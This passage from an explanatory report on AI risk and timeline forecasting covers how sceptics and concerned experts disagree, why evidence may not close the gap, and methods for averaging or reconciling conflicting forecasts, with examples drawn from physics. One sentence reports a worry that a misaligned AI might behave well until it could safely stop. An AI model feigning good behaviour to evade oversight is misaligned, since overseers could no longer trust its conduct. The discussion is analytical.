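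Even the best questions were only slightly informative in absolute terms. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, or stop 5% of its voters from taking part in a national election. Knowing the answer would give the superforecasters 3.6% of the information they would get from knowing whether AI causes extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

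Experts thought such an event would more than double the risk of extinction. A reader asked why, since a frightening incident could also make governments act. McCaslin and colleagues replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the concerned group in the earlier collaboration had expected deadly incidents to lower the risk.

The collaboration's own results were less consistent than this suggests. Participants estimated the risk both if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events and if it did not. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimates were 37% if this happened and 23% if it did not. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the figures were 17% and 23%. The wording may have changed along with the time allowed, but the event raised the group's estimate in one version and lowered it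 in the other, so it could count as evidence for either side.

### Why this gap is harder to close than gaps about capabilities

People who disagree about a future benchmark score can soon check who was right, but people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can observe only events that make it more or less likely.

At the end of the collaboration, the sceptics' estimate was 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 830, and the concerned group's was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, to reach the concerned group's estimate a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A consistent sceptic also can't expect to find such evidence soon, because someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise the estimate to 1%.

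Even evidence that both groups interpret in the same way can push their estimates further apart. Suppose an incident is eight times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Observing it would multiply both groups' odds of catastrophe by eight, raising the sceptics' estimate to about 1% and the concerned group's to 67%. The gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 66. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would lower the sceptics' estimate to 0.015% and the concerned group's to 3%, narrowing the gap to three points.

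Years without serious harm could therefore narrow the gap only if both groups agree that dangerous AI would have caused such harm by then. The concerned group expects the greatest danger after AI becomes much more capable than people, and some of its members worry that a misaligned system would behave well until it could safely stop. The group therefore sees years without harm before AI reaches that level as only weak evidence of safety.

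## How to reconcile conflicting forecasts, and when to average

When no evidence is likely to settle a disagreement soon, people often average the forecasts. This works well if the forecasts concern the same event and their errors partly cancel. Otherwise, averaging can hide a fault that reconciling the forecasts first might have exposed.

### Why averages are often accurate

Part of the case for averaging is arithmetic. For any set of numerical forecasts,

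squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

where the variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. It can't be negative, so by this measure averaging is at least as good as picking a forecast at random.

Suppose one forecast gives 2030, another gives 2060, and the event happens in 2040. The squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Subtracting the variance of the two forecasts, 225, leaves 25, which is the squared error of their average date, 2045. The average is therefore five years off. If the event happens in 2028 instead, the average is 17 years off, while the better forecast is two years off. Averaging is a safeguard when people can't tell which forecast is better, but it won't always beat the better one.

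In practice, averaging usually helps. A 1989 review by the decision analyst Robert Clemen concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work about as well as complicated ones. In Steinhardt's 2023 comparison of AI forecasts, the pooled predictions from Metaculus were among the best. An older example comes from physics, where Henry Cavendish measured the Earth's density 29 times in 1797 and 1798. The last 23 results, taken after he fitted a stiffer wire to his apparatus, had a standard deviation of 3.5%. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) converts the average of those 23 into a value for the strength of gravity that is within 0.34% of the modern figure.

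The benefit depends on how far the errors cancel. If each of n forecasts has an error with standard deviation s, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging four forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging four forecasts reduces the typical error by only 21%, and no number of forecasts can reduce it by more than 29%. If every forecaster uses the same wrong series of chip prices, averaging doesn't remove the resulting error.

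The forecasts must also have the same target. One of Epoch AI's pools mixes dates for transformative AI with a date for whole brain emulation, so it is unclear which event the result describes.

### Three pooling rules

A linear average of two probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, is

p = w1·p1 + w2·p2

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds, p / (1 − p), and then multiplies:

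odds = (odds1)^w1 × (odds2)^w2

A weighted mixture applies the linear average to whole distributions. Each year's probability is the weighted average of its probabilities in the individual forecasts, so a mixture of two very different forecasts has two peaks.

The choice of averaging rule matters most when forecasts are far apart. In the collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. With equal weights, the linear average is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. Dividing the sceptics' estimate by ten would barely change the linear average but cut the geometric mean of odds to 0.5%. A single forecaster who gives a probability of zero brings the geometric mean of odds to zero, whatever the others forecast.

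Epoch AI combined the models' forecasts in a weighted mixture. The models start from rival assumptions, so Epoch treated each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions are true, and got a median of 2089. It used the geometric mean of odds for the judgements of individuals and groups, who had already considered many kinds of evidence, and got a median of 2045.

The mixture depends heavily on its weights. Epoch AI's eight staff members gave the biological anchors model from 14% to 83% of the weight. One person's weights give a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2050 when applied to the five models' published probabilities, and another's give 41%. The weights also add to 100%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that every model is wrong. Cotra reserved 10% for that possibility within her own model.

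If two forecasts rule each other out, no method of combining them can produce a sensible single date. The table shows the results of pooling two normal distributions with medians of 2030 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of three years.

| Forecast | Median | Chance of the event between 2040 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 2030 | 0.04% |
| Late forecast | 2060 | 0.04% |
| Equal mixture | 2045 | 0.04% |
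| Geometric mean of odds, applied to each year | 2045 | 99.97% |

Both forecasts almost exclude the 2040s, but the geometric mean of their odds puts nearly all the probability there. The mixture preserves the disagreement, but reporting only its median hides it. The median is also unstable, moving from 2036 to 2054 when the early forecast's weight drops from 51% to 49%.

The textbook *Forecasting* recommends a mixture of its two estimates, but its result of 2–3 years between breakthroughs falls between them, where a real mixture would have little probability.

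### A procedure for reconciliation

These steps put the cheapest checks early and leave pooling until last.

1. Record each estimate, with its inputs and uncertainty, before anyone compares them. Once forecasters have seen each other's answers, nobody can be sure how independent later agreement is.
2. Align the target. Write one definition with one deadline and get a new answer from each method. If a method can't address that definition, keep its forecast separate.
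3. Convert the answers to a common quantity, such as the probability of the event by 2040.
4. List the inputs that the methods share, including data, software and people, and look for separate evidence on each.
5. Exchange inputs one at a time. Run each method with the other's value for a single input and see how much of the gap closes.
6. Find a near-term observation on which the methods differ, and write down what each one predicts.
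7. Revise whatever the evidence shows to be wrong, even if the correction widens the gap.
8. Pool the disagreement that remains, using a rule that suits its cause.

Shared inputs can be hard to spot because they may pass through several people. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) retells a parable about a retired ship's captain who fires a gun at noon each day. He sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets the clock by the gun. Their times always agree, but neither man checks his against anything else. AI forecasts could form a similar loop if modellers adjusted their inputs to match a survey whose respondents had read about the models.

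A near-term observation can break such a loop. The forecasts based on 2020 inputs and those based on later data differ by about ten years on when AI will have 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020. Nobody could check that date for more than a decade, but the old forecasts also assumed that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, while the measured rate is 3.0-fold. After two years, these rates give total gains of 1.7-fold and 9-fold, and even a rough measurement could distinguish them.

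### Dividing a gap among its inputs

The biological anchors case shows how to swap inputs between forecasts. In the old forecasts, physical computation grew 2.8-fold a year, while in Epoch AI's data it grew 3.6-fold. Two disputed inputs give four combinations to calculate.

| Physical computation, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Years to cover 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
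| 2.8 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 3.6 | 1.3 | 17.9 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | 11.6 |

The gap is 9.8 years. Correcting algorithms first removes 8.4 years of it, and then correcting physical computation removes the other 1.4. In the reverse order, correcting physical computation removes 3.5 years and correcting algorithms removes 6.3. Both calculations are right, so reporting either 8.4 or 6.3 years as "the" contribution of algorithms would be misleading.

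The order of the corrections matters because the wait in years is 12 / (a + b), where a and b are the yearly growth of physical computation and algorithms in orders of magnitude. When a is small, the wait is longer, so a given increase in b saves more time. Whichever correction is made first is therefore credited with 2.1 years that the other could also have saved.

Averaging over the two orders gives 7.3 years for algorithms and 2.4 for physical computation. Economists call these averages Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them for dividing the gains from cooperation. Ten disputed inputs can be changed in more than 3.6 million orders, but calculating the averages takes only 1,024 model runs, one for each combination of old and new values.

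Another solution is to divide the gap in a unit where the inputs add up. Effective compute grew 0.47 orders of magnitude a year faster than the old forecasts assumed, and algorithms account for 77% of that difference whichever input is updated first. When the gap is measured in years, their share is 64% or 86% depending on which input is updated first, and averages 75%.

Exchanging inputs one at a time can miss a fault that involves two of them. Under the medium-horizon anchor in Cotra's model, effective compute had to grow by about 11.5 orders of magnitude from GPT-3's level. This takes 19.2 years with physical computation growing 2.8-fold a year and algorithmic progress halving the requirement every two years. Raising algorithmic progress to threefold a year shortens the wait by only 0.2 years because the model limits total algorithmic improvement. Removing the limit alone changes nothing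 because progress at the original rate would not reach it in time. Making both changes shortens the wait by 6.8 years, to 12.4. An analyst who tried each change separately would have dismissed both, so pairs of inputs that affect the same part of a model are worth testing together.

The exchange also doesn't show which value is right. Different spending forecasts accounted for much of the gap between the superforecasters' version of the Direct Approach and the original, but only data on actual training costs could show which forecast was more accurate.

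### Formal methods

Statisticians have developed more exact versions of some of these steps. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare a forecaster with a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't form a triangle. The surveyor uses geometry to adjust the measurements, and a forecaster can use the laws of probability to adjust inconsistent estimates. In one of their examples, someone might estimate the chance of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years both from detailed scenarios and from an economic model. The mathematics is the same whether the estimates come from one person using two methods or from two people.

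In their "internal" approach, an analyst assumes that the person has consistent beliefs but reports them with some error, and looks for the consistent set that best fits the answers. Suppose someone puts the chance of dying from cancer at 35%, the chance of developing it at 40%, and the chance of dying from it after developing it at 70%. The last two answers imply a 28% chance of dying from cancer, which conflicts with the direct answer of 35%. If all three answers have independent errors of the same size in percentage points, the 28% figure is more precise than the direct answer and gets about 1.5 times as much weight, so the reconciled estimate is 31%.

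The result of this calculation depends on how the analyst measures error. Good Judgment's superforecasters directly estimated the probability of Carlsmith's scenario at 1%, but their estimates for its six steps multiply to 0.2%. If all seven estimates have the same error in percentage points, the product gets about 500 times the weight of the direct estimate and the result stays at 0.2%. If they have the same error in log odds, the direct estimate gets about twice the weight of the product and the result is 0.6%. Lindley and colleagues suggest log odds for small probabilities, which makes sense here because an error of five percentage points is minor for an estimate of 50% but is five times the size of an estimate of 1%.

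Their "external" approach treats forecasts as evidence about the world. An investigator estimates how likely a forecaster would be to give a particular answer if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, then applies Bayes' rule. In one example, the investigator starts at 50% and knows that the forecaster tends to be too cautious, so a forecast of 67% becomes 75% and one of 82% becomes 92%. The best estimate can therefore lie outside the range of the forecasts, whereas a weighted average cannot.

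Both approaches require estimates of how reliable each forecast is and how its errors relate to those of the others. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may be very hard to get. They also assume that the investigator's own beliefs are consistent, because otherwise someone would have to reconcile those first. AI forecasts of distant events have little track record from which to estimate reliability.

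Bayesian melding handles the case in which people have opinions about both the inputs and the output of a model. Raftery and others first developed it to estimate the growth of whale populations, and Poole and Raftery revised the method in 2000. Alkema, Raftery and Clark (2007), in *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding*, applied it to epidemics. Their model turns four inputs, such as the infection rate and the year the epidemic began, into a series of yearly infection levels. Beliefs about the inputs therefore imply a distribution for the output, p*(output). Experts also have direct beliefs about the output, p(output), for example that less than 10% of adults had HIV in 1980. Melding combines the two as

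pooled distribution ∝ p*(output)^α × p(output)^(1 − α)

where α sets how much weight the model gets, and ∝ means that the analyst rescales the result so that its probabilities add up to 1. The analyst then draws thousands of sets of inputs, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to runs that fit the experts' beliefs and the data from clinics. For cities in Uganda, this gave a 95% prediction interval of 2% to 7% for HIV prevalence in 2010.

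A forecaster could do the same with a compute extrapolation by giving more weight to runs whose dates fit an expert survey and whose early years fit measured progress. This reweighting would revise the inputs as well as the date. The AI Futures Project did a simpler version of this when it kept only the model runs that matched METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Melding can't repair a model with the wrong structure. Kelvin's model of the Earth had no moving interior, so melding would have changed the temperature or conductivity of the rock to fit the geologists' dates. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie, Presanis and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to several models at once and warns that the results may mislead if the evidence strongly conflicts. It recommends investigating and resolving the conflict before combining the models.

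*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) describes a test called node-splitting, which can help find the conflict. The analyst chooses one quantity in a model, estimates it separately from two sets of evidence, and compares the results. Each test needs a new run of the model, and testing every quantity will produce some false alarms by chance. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) adds that the test is better at locating a conflict than at identifying its type.

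### Allowing for unexplained disagreement

Stated uncertainties are usually too small. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. If the errors were normally distributed and the stated uncertainties correct, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than two combined standard deviations. In the four main groups of data, 16% to 35% did. Fewer than one pair in a million should differ by more than five standard deviations, but 2% to 12% did. Long-range AI forecasts have had far less testing than laboratory measurements, so their stated uncertainties are unlikely to be more accurate.

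One remedy is to multiply every stated uncertainty by the same factor until the disagreement looks normal. This widens the combined estimate but doesn't move it. Another is to add a term for unexplained disagreement, so that each result is the true value plus its stated error plus an unknown error specific to the method. For two forecasts with independent stated errors, a simple estimate of the extra variance is

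τ² = (gap² − s1² − s2²) / 2

or zero if that is negative. The table applies both remedies to forecasts of 2032 and 2047, with standard deviations of four and six years. Here τ is 9.3 years.

| Method of combining | Combined date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by stated precision | 2037 | 3.3 years |
| Multiply both uncertainties by 2.1 | 2037 | 6.9 years |
| Add the extra term | 2039 | 7.5 years |

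The combined forecast in the first row is clearly overconfident, because it is more certain than either original even though the two disagree by 15 years. The added term moves the date later because it weights the two forecasts more equally. In simulations, *Bayesian model selection* (2021) found that adding a term was safer, because it still worked well when multiplication was the correct model, while multiplication could give unreliable results when the added term was correct.

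Both remedies treat all methods alike, which can penalise good ones for an outlier's errors. Merkatas and colleagues instead let groups of results have different amounts of extra uncertainty. Their approach requires many results, but most AI questions have only a few methods. With two methods, the estimate of τ depends on a single difference between forecasts.

*Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* recommends t-distributions for combining forecasts because they assign more probability to large errors than normal distributions do. If two forecasts are far apart, combining normal distributions produces one peak between them, while combining t-distributions can leave a peak near each forecast.

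None of this helps when the methods share an error. The extra term measures how much the methods disagree, so it would have been close to zero for the three anchors that agreed in August 2026.

### The danger of tuning towards agreement

A search for errors can create false agreement. In 1935 physicists published a value for the speed of light of 299,774 kilometres a second. According to Isaac, three measurements made with another method over the next six years came within three kilometres a second of it. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of four, but the modern value is about 17 higher.

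Birge later noted that eight results, from six investigators using four methods, had agreed twice as well as expected from their stated errors. He suspected that an experimenter with an odd result looks for faults until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops. Each correction may fix a real fault, but the experimenter doesn't notice any that remain.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002) describes another case, from particle physics. Six measurements of one quantity made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Nothing known about the experimental procedures explains the change.

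Bailey's data are also consistent with herding. The largest disagreements were in studies where several laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. In those studies, 35% of pairs of measurements differed by more than two standard deviations, compared with 16% in nuclear and particle physics. Some of the laboratories may have been less skilled, but the figure was still 23% in comparisons between national standards laboratories.

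Forecasters have the same incentive to stop when a date sounds reasonable. One defence is blind analysis. When physicists at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, an outsider secretly changed the speed of the clock that timed the data. Six teams then analysed the data, each with its own additional hidden shift, and learned the true result only after they had finished and decided to publish.

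A forecasting group could ask an outsider to add a secret number of years to every date its model produces. The forecasters would choose each input based on the evidence for it, then subtract the added years. They would still know that faster algorithmic progress means an earlier date, so someone could bias the inputs toward an earlier or later date. But they could not tell when the model had reached the date they wanted.

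It also helps to record whether each correction narrows or widens the gap. Correcting real errors should sometimes widen it, as it did when Epoch AI raised the growth rates in the Direct Approach. If ten corrections in a row narrow the gap, the forecasters may have been looking for errors in only one direction.

The best defence is an observation that no forecaster can adjust. Radar, which measures distance by timing a signal, helped correct the accepted speed of light. During the Second World War, engineers on a British system for guiding aircraft found that Birge's value for the speed of light gave systematically wrong distances. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting an American system for surveying, had the same problem. He checked the equipment and calculations, then used distances measured on the ground to calculate a speed of 299,792.4 km/s, which did not depend on what other laboratories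 considered reasonable.

### Gaps with no known cause

Sometimes a long search finds real errors but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Physicists have measured the gravitational constant, G, for more than a century, yet the 16 results that Merkatas and colleagues studied vary about four times as much as their typical stated uncertainty.

Several groups have found mistakes in their own work. A team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology had left out two corrections, including one for the air that its heavy test masses displaced. Adding them moved the result more than halfway to the consensus. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) found that it had applied one correction twice. Fixing this moved its result slightly further from the others.

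The BIPM result is still about 0.02% above the consensus value. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) reports that researchers tested whether stray magnetic fields caused the discrepancy and concluded that this was unlikely. The balance moved in 2016 to NIST, the US standards institute, where researchers modified it and used it again. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic in measurements of the gravitational constant* (2026) compares the balance's two ways of measuring G. The two methods' results differ in the same direction at both institutes, but the difference in the BIPM data is 106 parts per million with an uncertainty of 104, so it could be due to chance.

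CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, multiplied the uncertainties of all 16 results by 3.9. Bailey's general rule is that if nobody can find the cause of a disagreement, the uncertainty must include the spread of results. AI forecasters can follow this rule by adding the extra term or, if the methods rest on rival assumptions, by publishing a mixture that shows both peaks. Both options are less convenient than a single date, but they show the unexplained gap between the methods.

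### When averaging is enough

Reconciliation takes time and may not change many minds. The median sceptic in the collaboration on AI risk spent 80 hours on it, and the group's estimate hardly moved. But some of the most useful steps are quick. Aligning the definitions may take an afternoon, and dividing up the biological anchors gap took four short calculations. Forecasters can start with these steps and stop if the results explain the disagreement.

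Averaging straight away makes sense when many people answer the same question using different information, and their answers differ no more than their past errors would suggest. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable rule if each person has considered all the evidence and nobody gives a probability close to zero or one without good reason. Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody has a relevant track record, because choosing weights after seeing the answers creates another chance to tune the result.

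A large gap between forecasts may also not matter for a particular decision. If a company would make the same investment whether AI reaches some capability in 2030 or 2060, it doesn't need to reconcile the forecasts. But suppose a government needs ten years to build a safeguard. If it plans for the average, 2045, it will start in 2035, which is 15 years too late if the early forecast is right and 15 years sooner than necessary if the late one is right. The government should compare how bad each mistake would be and find out why the forecasts differ before it chooses a date.
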